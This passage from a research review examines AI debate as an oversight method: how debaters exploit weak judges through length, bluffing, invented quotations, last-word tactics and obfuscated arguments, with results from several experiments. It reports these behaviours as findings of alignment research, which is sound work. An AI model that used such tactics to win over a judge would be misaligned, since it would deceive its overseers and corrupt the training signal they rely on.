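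If GPT-3.5-Turbo gained as much from being right as GPT-4-Turbo does, its honest rating would be about 40, and it would win about half its debates against a lying GPT-4-Turbo. If it gained nothing, it would win 36%. Weaker debaters gain less from being right, so the true figure probably lies between 36% and 50%. This is a rough estimate, partly because the ratings average over several judges and the 76% figure does not. On these numbers, being right was worth about as much as the difference in skill between the two models.

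Computing power alone can also create a gap between two debaters that are the same model with the same word limit. Claude 2.1 was rated 79 points higher when it chose from four arguments than when it wrote only one. The rating formula predicts that the version with four attempts would beat the other about 61% of the time, averaged over debates in which it is right and debates in which it is wrong.

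Khan and colleagues also tested unequal length. In a tournament judged by GPT-4-Turbo, they told each of six debaters to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Debaters who wrote more earned clearly higher ratings. Each debater argued for both answers, so those who wrote more did not have the correct answer more often. The researchers attributed the effect to verbosity bias and imposed the word limit on everyone. Some of the extra words may have contained better arguments, but the result is still direct evidence that an untrained debater can gain by writing more than its opponent.

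### Extra attempts for the proposer or the critic

The research group Arcadia Alignment varied each side's effort separately. Its debates have a proposer, a critic and a weaker judge model, and in the longest version the proposer also writes a rebuttal. The group measured the proposer's accuracy rather than the judge's.

For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That makes more than 50,000 pieces of text, at a cost of about $500 per question. The judge gave every complete exchange a score, which was its probability that the solution was correct. The researchers then worked backwards through the exchanges:

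1. For each critique, they calculated the score the proposer could expect if it submitted the best of several rebuttals.
2. For each solution, they used those results to calculate the expected score if the critic submitted the most damaging of several critiques.
3. They ranked the solutions by the scores that remained, and calculated how often the best of several solutions was actually correct.

They did not need to generate new text each time they changed the number of attempts. If a player draws n times from a pool of N texts and submits the best one drawn, the chance of submitting the text with rank k, where rank N is the best, is

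(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws is better than this text, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse. With 50 solutions, the top one has a 2% chance of being submitted after one draw and an 18% chance after ten. The researchers could therefore give the proposer ten attempts and the critic one, or give both ten.

They used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong but sometimes got right. The questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and mathematical proofs written for the proof checker Lean.

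Without a critic, giving the proposer more attempts led to judge hacking on the programming problems, meaning that the proposer convinced the judge more often but was correct less often. On the visual puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy again on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer also won more often. A rebuttal gives the proposer a second turn and the last word, which seems to have helped wrong answers win on the Lean proofs.

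A debate with more rounds also uses more text, so it might help only because the models do more work. To test this, the researchers removed the critic and let the proposer think for as many tokens (word fragments) as the longest critique and rebuttal had used. The extra thinking improved accuracy on all three sets. Debate was more accurate than extra thinking on the programming problems and the puzzles, but less accurate on the Lean proofs. Arcadia Alignment suggests that these proofs depend more on long, uninterrupted reasoning.

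On two of the three sets, then, critique and rebuttal added something that the same amount of solitary thinking did not. But this compares debate with a proposer working alone, so it does not show what happens when one debater gets more tokens than the other.

Giving the sides unequal numbers of attempts tests that question more directly. Whether the critic had one attempt or ten made no clear difference to proposer accuracy, even when the proposer had ten. This is encouraging because it suggests that giving a proposer more attempts than its critic doesn't favour wrong answers. But the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, and ten attempts put far less pressure on a judge than training does.

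The average also hides differences between questions. On five of the ten programming problems, giving the critic more attempts improved accuracy because it was more likely to find an input on which the wrong program failed. On another problem, even the best critique contained no working counterexample, and extra attempts reduced accuracy. When a critic cannot find a flaw that the judge can check, choosing the most damaging critique may just select the most convincing rhetoric.

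Even a winning counterexample can contain a mistake. One problem is to find the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer's formula was wrong but happened to fit the sample case. In one critique, the critic found no counterexample, and the judge still gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic considered three points in a row, with the walker starting in the middle, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The formula gives six steps for this case, and the critic claimed that the true answer was four. It is actually five, because the walker takes one step to reach an end and then four on average to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula fails, but the judge accepted an incorrect calculation.

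Critics sometimes hurt their own case by making many accusations. The researchers had switched off the debaters' private reasoning to save money, so critics often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. The researchers say the judge had become suspicious by then. A judge may have no such reason for suspicion in a debate like the one about the pump, where each claim is hard to check.

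Averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques may be a better use of a critic's extra attempts than selecting the most damaging one. According to a follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post, averaging improved accuracy a great deal, while selection added little in most settings.

### Whether the judge can use the argument

Debates that helped human judges in a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had mixed effects on AI judges. In these debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each about little-known scientific and technological developments. Among AI judges given no prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

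Carro and colleagues point out that the AI judges probably knew many of the facts already. An honest debater can do little to improve a judge that starts out right 85% of the time, but a dishonest debater can make it much less accurate. The human judges started below 50%, so they had more room to improve. The researchers did not vary the number of rounds or the strength of the debaters, so the experiments cannot show whether a longer debate would have helped the AI judges or misled them further.

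Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at when a critic helps, using five pairings of a strong debater model with a weaker judge model on programming problems and visual puzzles. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. The researchers compared debate with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defended its solution unopposed. They averaged judges' scores on recognising correct solutions and on recognising wrong ones, so that a judge could not do well by approving everything.

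Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges approved fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected about as many correct ones as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for faulty work.

More text from the proposer's side did not make up for the lack of a critic. On the programming problems, adding a second, independent consultant doubled the computation spent on consultancy but did not close the gap with debate.

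In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections as evidence without checking them. With only five pairings, it is hard to tell which condition matters more, or whether both reflect more capable models.

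However, judges behaved very differently when a critic took part. Without a critic, the open model gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With one, it did so in 16% to 31%. A judge that stops checking when someone raises an objection gains little from a longer debate, because each new speech gives it more to summarise. In the pump debate, the honest debater needs to mention the model number only once if the judge looks up the recall notice, but a judge who relies on what the two sides have said still has twelve claims and four answers to weigh.

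## Do models trained to win debates learn to win by volume?

In most of the experiments so far, the debaters had not been rewarded for winning, so they could not learn what sways a particular judge. Reinforcement learning lets them learn this by rewarding each of many attempts and making the habits that earned more reward more common. If long speeches win, training will make speeches longer, even if nobody asked for length.

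### The first trained debaters

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained debaters based on Claude 2 to argue over questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset. The judge could not see the story. Each debater wrote one speech without seeing its opponent's and could quote as much of the story as it liked. Debaters did not try to win by pasting in the whole story, which Radhakrishnan was ready to penalise, and the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during training.

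The judge was also learning from the correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, so a trick that fooled it early might have stopped working later. Radhakrishnan also matched debaters of unequal strength, which few researchers have done. Judge accuracy depended heavily on the difference in strength, though less so after the judge was trained.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, used the same kind of question and kept the judge fixed while training the debaters. At each turn, a small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote two versions of its speech. The researchers continued the debate to its end from each version, then trained the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points.

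These debaters did learn to supply more material, quoting 96% more words from the story by the end of training than at the start. That probably helped the judge, which knew the story only through quotations. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent quoted 70% less by the end, although that trend was barely significant. It also became repetitive, with 98% of the quoted text in its second speech repeated from its first.

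Neither experiment tested the judge's weaknesses very hard. The two sides had identical roles, and neither had the last word. Refutation also hardly mattered in Arnesen and colleagues' debates. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading speeches by two models that never saw each other's arguments. If opponents barely answer each other, a debater gains little by making more claims than its opponent can answer. Arnesen and colleagues leave open the possibility that stronger models will learn to confuse the judge and draw debates out.

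### A critic with no word limit

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and gave the two sides different roles, proposer and critic. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was supervising a model better at the task than itself.

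The proposer and the critic could each think privately for as long as they liked before writing the text the judge would see. In the preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic came to win almost every debate, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed.

The critic was winning by volume. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward longer arguments, though the number of accusations may have mattered more than the length.

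Another of their results may explain why models learn such tricks so easily. When the researchers trained a model to give correct answers, it earned much higher reward on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When they trained it to convince the judge, the gap was much smaller. They suggest this is because the judge has the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas any one piece of mathematical knowledge helps with only a few. A critic can write a long critique of any solution, but skill at spotting misused inequalities helps only when a solution contains one.

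Honest persuasion seems harder to learn. In a separate test, the researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or rarely changed.

### What the word limit achieved

The researchers then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words on critiques and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar results, so the researchers pooled them. They compared debate with training the same model on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and with training it on the correct answers.

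| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic under a word limit | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. The gain is only about two percentage points, though it is probably real. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but say this figure is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

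More importantly, without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell after its peak even though its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Training with a critic is therefore much more useful on tasks with no answer key, where nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

The judge's reliability also held up for much longer with a critic. The researchers measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

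MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, and FN is the number it rejects. TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FP is the number it accepts. A score of 1 means every verdict is right, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information about which solutions are correct.

This measure and accuracy can rank judges differently. Suppose that 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is right 80% of the time, but it is useless for training and by convention scores 0. The doubtful judge in the earlier example was right only 35% of the time, but it scores about 0.16 because it accepts correct solutions at a higher rate than incorrect ones.

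Some of debate's advantage may come from slower training. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The proposer so had less chance to find the judge's weaknesses in the same number of steps. Training the proposer without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much this matters.

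Still, the proposers' behaviour suggests that the critic made a difference. Without a critic, the proposer learned to write the judge's verdict into its own solution, impersonating either the judge or an opponent who could find nothing wrong. It did this in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%.

In one example, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The proposer answered 128, assuming that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. But the secretary may have typed it in the morning, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon, which makes 704 orders. The proposer's solution continued for several hundred more words,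 in which an imaginary opponent and judge approved each step. The real judge accepted the solution, though a critic could have exposed the mistake in one sentence.

In the runs without a critic, the judge's responses also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as training went on, and its checks became more superficial. This happened because the solutions had changed in ways that gave it less reason to check. Fatigue does not explain the change, since the judge stayed the same throughout training and did not remember earlier cases. With a critic, the late-stage proposer did not show these habits, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

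### Bluffing and the rebuttal

A short critique can expose a real error. In one problem, the proposer had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. It calculated a lower bound for one quantity and based its answer on that bound without checking that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that it could not, and the judge agreed.

Rejecting a short critique can also take a lot of work. In a problem about logarithms, the proposer's solution was correct, but the critic claimed in fewer than 100 words that it contradicted itself over a special case. The judge went through the algebra several times and wrote well over 1,000 words before rejecting the claim. So even with the word limit, answering the critique took more work than making it, and this judge had the capacity to do that work.

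Critics often conceded that a solution was correct early in training but rarely did later. In different runs, critics were told either to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against the proposer, but after training they behaved the same way under both instructions. They pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbles won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. With the 150-word limit, the critic used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

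The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge could no longer do the reasoning that had defeated the logarithm bluff. The critic began to bluff boldly, and the judge often accepted its claims. The critic invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and wrote in capital letters.

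This weaker judge's verdicts were most reliable when the proposer could rebut the critique, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order. A proposer trained with the weak judge and a rebuttal was almost as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal didn't help the normal judge, because it was already reliable without one.

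The rebuttals were not much better than the critiques. The proposer also used bold type and capitals, and made accusations against the critic. But the judge focused more on the mathematics, possibly because it now had two conflicting accounts and could not just repeat one of them. The rebuttal also gave the proposer the last word, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the extra round or from the change of final speaker.

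*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky and colleagues, reports that rebuttals made almost no difference in their debates between untrained models, but warns against concluding that rebuttals are useless in training. An untrained critic rarely invents quotations, so a rebuttal has less to correct.

### A critic with the last word

Wells and colleagues published a similar experiment in July 2026, a month before Kenton and colleagues. Their proposers also became more accurate, but their judges became much less reliable.

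The debates used two formats. In the shorter one, the proposer gives a solution, the critic attacks it and the judge decides. The longer one adds a rebuttal by the proposer and a final response by the critic, so the critic speaks last in both.

With a weak judge, debate made the proposer more accurate than training without a critic did, but less accurate than training on the correct answers did. With a judge as capable as the debaters, the methods gave similar results. These comparisons come from a single random seed, and Wells and colleagues had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for training without a critic. They regard the comparisons as early signs rather than firm evidence.

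During training, the critic learned to reject every solution. It repeatedly called solutions incomplete or short of a proof, whether or not it could find an error. In the longer format, it also learned to agree with the proposer at first and then call the solution wrong in its final turn. This tactic makes sense because the early agreement leaves the proposer nothing specific to rebut in its second turn, and the proposer can't reply to the final attack.

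This is a last-mover advantage, in which the final speaker can make a claim without having to defend it. In the longer format with the weak judge, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The stronger judge's verdicts worsened in the same way, but more slowly. Yet the proposer's accuracy rose throughout training.

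Wells and colleagues limited each piece of text to 768 tokens, or a little under 600 words, which is several times as much as Kenton and colleagues allowed. The critic succeeded within that limit through tone and timing, so a length limit alone doesn't prevent judge hacking.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
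| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the same model as the debaters |
| Problems | Competition mathematics with room to improve | Harder problems from MATH, an older dataset |
| Private reasoning | Any length | Up to 768 tokens |
| Critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge's reliability | Held up well with the normal judge | Fell, especially with the weak judge |
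| Proposer accuracy | Rose, then stayed near its peak | Rose |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by restricting its reasoning. When nearly every solution is correct, the only way a critic can win often is to get correct solutions rejected. If 19 solutions in 20 are right, a critic that attacks only real errors wins at most 5% of debates. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the solutions were wrong at the start, so an honest critic had many more real errors to find.

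Restricting the proposer's reasoning brings back some errors, but it also restricts the critic's. A critic limited to a few hundred words of reasoning may be unable to check a difficult solution, but it can call any solution incomplete without checking it. Critics with no limit on their reasoning had a better chance of finding a real flaw.

The quality of the judge probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues' critic bluffed most when they weakened the judge, and Wells and colleagues saw the fastest decline with the small Llama model. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. Running the Gemini experiment with 600-word critiques, or the Qwen experiment with 100-word ones, would be more informative.

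### Does it matter if the critic wins too often?

Accuracy can keep rising under a harsh judge because training depends on differences in reward between attempts. Wells and colleagues had the model attempt each problem eight times and compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. If the critic makes the judge equally harsh on all eight attempts, each reward falls by the same amount as the average, so the differences stay the same.

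But a model learns less from a harsh judge. Suppose that four of the eight attempts are correct and the judge gives each attempt a single verdict. If it accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it will reject all eight about a third of the time, and the model will then learn nothing from that problem. If it accepts 80% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, all eight verdicts will agree less than 1% of the time. Averaging several votes on each attempt, as Kenton and colleagues did, makes it less likely that all eight attempts get the same score, provided that the votes differ.

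Once the critic wins almost every time, there is very little left to learn from. This probably explains why accuracy collapsed in Kenton and colleagues' unlimited runs but rose in Wells and colleagues' experiment, where the judge was harsh yet still favoured correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues ran another test that supports this explanation. Using the weakened judge, they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The proposer soon learned to ignore its instructions, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. The critic kept claiming to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge kept accepting these claims. Even so, the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as in debates without these instructions.

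In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say the critic's advantage is partly what they want, because a solution has to be overwhelmingly convincing to survive a hostile critic. They are less comfortable with the bluffing. If a critic needs a word limit to stop it from fooling the judge, that limit may also stop it from explaining a subtle error, and the judge may then reward flawed solutions.

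Wells and colleagues take a similar view. They accept that dishonest critiques may be tolerable if only the quality of the solutions matters, but think judge hacking may be their most important finding. Carro and colleagues, reviewing both experiments, call debate training promising and the exploitation of judges an unsolved problem.

In both experiments, one model played both roles, so the model that developers keep after training has also learned to write the critic's speeches. Kenton and colleagues hope that debate will prevent a model from learning that the ends justify the means, as it might if it repeatedly gained reward by cheating. A model that gains reward by inventing quotations as the critic could learn that same lesson. Neither experiment tested whether the trained model became less honest at other tasks. Using separate models for the two roles would avoid the problem but double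 the memory needed for training.

A harsh critic may also be more harmful than these mathematics experiments suggest. Both counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, however it was written. If a critic always complains that something is missing, the proposer has a reason to add detail and answer objections nobody has made. That padding can't change whether a final answer in mathematics is right, but it would make a policy report worse, because readers use the whole text.

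## Can a false argument cost little to make and too much to refute?

In the pump debate, the honest debater knows what is wrong with each of the twelve claims and lacks only the space to explain it. It would be worse off if it couldn't find the mistakes. A dishonest debater may be able to cause this by making an argument so large that neither side can find the false step with reasonable effort, even though both know the conclusion is false.

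This is the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in debates between people, after finding ways to stop several simpler kinds of cheating (*Debate update*, 2020).

### Icebergs and water pipes

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The debaters understood the physics, but the judges did not. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, because they were looking for a format in which honesty had a clear advantage.

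Free-form debates fell short of this, even when capable judges spent about an hour on them, because the dishonest debater kept steering the debate away from the weak parts of its case. The researchers therefore made the debates recursive. Each debater split its argument into two to four claims, the other side objected, and the next round covered only one disputed claim. Whoever won the last and smallest dispute won the debate.

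Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording. "The displacement of the iceberg" might or might not include the air inside, and a debater could switch meanings depending on which claim was under attack. The researchers added cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the later rounds. In debates between people, who can't be copied, a teammate could stand in for the copy.

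That left arguments too large or confusing for either debater to understand. Barnes met one while playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one pipe than from another. Without friction, the two jets had to reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, suggested that one jet would go further. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the flaw.

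A judge comparing the two cases as wholes might well have preferred the one about perpetual motion. Recursion is meant to avoid that comparison because an unqualified judge may get it wrong. The rules therefore treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it, and the Bernoulli argument wins under that rule.

### A recipe for getting lost

By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. The dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps prove the wrong answer. The debater asserts the subclaim and that it implies the answer, then defends each assertion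 in the same way when challenged.

In the pump debate, the dishonest debater could drop its twelve claims and make just two:

1. The joints in the burst mains were already loose before the frost.
2. If they were loose, vibration from the pump had loosened them and caused the bursts.

The honest debater knows that the pump did not cause the bursts, so at least one of these claims is false. But nobody inspected the joints before the frost, so the honest debater can't tell which. The first claim is false if the joints were tight, and the second is false if they were loose. If the honest debater guesses and attacks the first claim, the dishonest debater can split it again, into the claims that the mains were losing water in the autumn and that only loose joints could have caused such a loss.

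The dishonest debater doesn't know where the mistake is either, and doesn't need to. After enough rounds, either the debate has reached a claim that happens to be true, which is easy to defend, or the debater has collected enough false assumptions for its conclusion to follow from them.

### One false claim in four

Barnes and Christiano show how this works in formal logic. Write P ⇒ Q for "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Suppose a debater wants to defend F, which is false. It picks some proposition A that both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

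- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

F follows from these two claims, so the judge will find nothing wrong with the reasoning. Only (2) is false if A is true, and only (1) is false if A is false, so finding the false claim means finding out whether A is true.

The debater then picks two more propositions, B and C, that are also 50% likely to be true. It uses B to defend (1) and C to defend (2):

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
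- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Again, each pair implies the claim it supports. These four are the leaves of the argument, meaning the claims that nobody has split further. There are four cases:

| A | The proposition that matters | The only false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | (1.1) |
| False | B is false | (1.2) |
| True | C is true | (2.1) |
| True | C is false | (2.2) |

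In the first row, A is false and B is true, so B ⇒ A is false. Claim (1.2) is true because its premise is that false statement, and both (2.1) and (2.2) are true because A ⇒ F is true whenever A is false. The other rows work the same way. If the debaters' uncertainties about A, B and C are independent, each leaf has a 25% chance of being the false one.

The debater could have defended A more simply by claiming B and B ⇒ A. But if A were true and B false, this would add a false claim to a part of the argument that had none, giving the honest debater another error to find. To avoid this, the debater defends any claim X by picking a proposition Y with a 50% chance of being true, then claiming Y ⇒ X and (Y ⇒ X) ⇒ X. Both claims are true if X is true, and exactly one is false if X is false, with Y determining which one.

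Each further level doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false. At depth d there are 2^d leaves, and any given leaf has a 2^−d chance of being false. A tree of depth 10 has 1,024 leaves, each about 99.9% likely to be true, and a tree of depth 20 has more than a million.

Each round splits one claim in two, so in a debate of depth 20 the dishonest debater needs only 20 splits and never has to write out the million or so claims at the leaves. The honest debater has to choose a branch at each split, and if it has to guess, it reaches the false leaf in about one debate in a million.

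### What random checking can find

A judge could check some steps at random. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the judge checks 20 different steps, the chance of finding the false one is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. To have a 95% chance, the judge has to check 950.

The chance of finding a false step depends heavily on how many there are. If 50 of the 1,000 were false, 20 checks would find at least one about 64% of the time, and fewer than 60 checks would give 95% confidence. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish an argument only if random checking would have found a flaw. The argument has to be small, or robust enough to remain correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

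More false steps do not always help the honest debater, because recursion can spread them thinly. In the dispute over a false count of primes, the opponent always knew which half of the range had the wrong count, but Barnes and colleagues considered debaters who can count exactly over short ranges and only estimate over long ones.

Suppose the dishonest debater's total is 1,000 too high. This debater estimates the count for each half and raises both estimates equally until they add up to the false total, so each half is about 500 too high. The honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so it has to pick one at random. After ten splits, the count for each piece is about one too high on average. After twenty, there are about a million pieces and only about a thousand errors, so if the debaters can then count exactly, they will most likely find that the count for the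 piece they reached is correct. In general, the honest debater will probably miss every error if the number of random choices is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors.

### RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly test whether such a number is prime without finding its factors. The honest debater gives the result of this test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely.

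The honest debater can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong. If it could always tell which half of the range contained the smaller factor, it would find that factor after about a thousand choices. Refuting the argument is therefore as hard as factoring the number, and RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can do that efficiently. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same strategy with more than two ranges at each step. The dishonest debater can divide the numbers into any number of ranges with almost no work.

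Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular argument would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. If so, failing to find a mistake in the honest debater's proof is good evidence that it has none, but failing to find a factor is not evidence of anything. The judge could learn to reject arguments that depend on a hopeless search. They worry about arguments whose flaws are harder to recognize, and they note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

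### Why an honest argument looks the same

The judge can't reject every long argument that might contain a hidden flaw, because some correct answers have only long arguments to support them. When the correct answer is one of these, a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, though it can't say where, much as the critic in Wells and colleagues' experiment learned to do.

The judge can hardly tell the two situations apart. In both, one debater presents a complicated argument and says that a flaw is unlikely, while the other says that a flaw is likely but cannot identify one. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, and almost certainly correct if it is dishonest. If a dishonest argument has one false step in 1,000, a judge who starts out 50% confident in the argument and finds 20 randomly chosen steps to be correct should become about 50.5%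 confident.

The honest arguments in the physics debates were long. Barnes and Christiano published one that had about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. The two debaters' probabilities for some claims were as close as 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to all be true, a judge who is 99% sure of each should be only 74% sure of the conclusion, and a judge who is 96% sure of each should be only 29% sure.

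Experts often don't need such long arguments themselves, because they use concepts they trust from experience. A debater who relies on such a concept has to justify it to a judge who has never used it. Even an honest debater may therefore have to defend an answer with an argument quite different from the reasoning that led to it, and may not know that argument well enough to say which parts are secure. According to a note beside one honest argument about icebergs, the honest side would probably lose if the judge examined a certain claim, because the argument's writer hadn't considered what supporting quotations were available.

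The honest debater could still win by convincing the judge that its opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. But sometimes the opponent would have missed the flaw, or the honest debater doesn't know whether the opponent would have found it. Sometimes the honest debater does know, but only from having seen many similar cases, and it cannot pass that experience on to the judge.

### More space does not help

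More space would let the honest debater answer all twelve claims in the original pump debate, but it would not help against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater doesn't know what to write. Both sides in the 2019 debates had the same 250-character limit per argument, and the dishonest debater could still use obfuscated arguments.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) discusses misleading arguments that sound plausible and take a lot of explaining to refute. A dishonest debater can use them to stall until the judge "runs out of patience". A more patient judge would solve that problem, since the refutation exists and the honest debater knows it. But patience helps against an obfuscated argument only if the debate can cover most of the steps.

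Extra computing power helps the honest debater, but the dishonest one can cancel the benefit with little effort. If the honest debater can search ten times as many leaves, the dishonest one can add four more levels of splitting, which multiplies the number of leaves by sixteen. In this idealised case, each extra round takes the dishonest debater only one more split but doubles the work of finding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) therefore say in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that an honest debater might need exponentially more compute than a dishonest one.

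An honest debater could refute a false argument by checking every step, but then there would be little reason to use recursion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) shows this for a debate in which one side's argument depends on a series of steps that neither side can verify directly. If the honest debater doesn't know which step to challenge, it has to work through all of them, and the debate takes as much computation as writing out the full argument.

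### Could the debaters expose the trick?

Readers of Barnes and Christiano's post suggested solutions, including letting the honest debater start a new debate about whether the argument is suspicious. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest debater could make its case. A physicist may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messy and another will be cleaner, but have no reason to offer except that many earlier problems went that way. An argument can therefore look suspicious to an expert and still seem fine to the judge. Barnes and Christiano suspect that debate, which tests reasoning people can set out step by step, is a poor way to test knowledge that comes from recognising patterns.

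Another reader suggested that both sides write out their entire case before the debate begins, in language the judge can understand, so that the honest debater could quote any contradiction or unsupported statement. The authors agreed that this works and said it was close to how they expected people to run debates in practice. But it works only if the whole argument is short enough to write down.

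This rule would defeat the dishonest debater in the RSA-2048 case, because that debater could never write out a check of every possible factor. It would probably also help with the physics questions, where an AI debater could go through an argument of a few hundred claims one by one.

The drawback is that debate can then settle fewer questions. Irving and colleagues had shown that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited time can decide any problem in the class PSPACE. This class includes problems that seem to require exponentially long calculations, such as working out who wins certain board games with perfect play. If the debaters' computing power is limited too, Barnes and Christiano say that the judge can trust answers only to problems in the class MA. For these problems, a debater can write out a proof of manageable length, and the judge can check it using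 random choices.

In the discussion of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one participant said that obfuscated arguments may be hard to build because the doubt has to be spread over many leaves, which is easy with the factors of a number but may often be difficult elsewhere. Another thought that weaker versions are common. For example, a debater asked to find the best of something can offer the best it has found so far while suspecting that more work would turn up something better. An opponent with somewhat more resources can then win, so one could run the debate twice, giving each side the extra resources in turn, and see whether the result changes. This would not help with RSA-2048, because no realistic increase in resources would find the factors.

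### How strong is the evidence?

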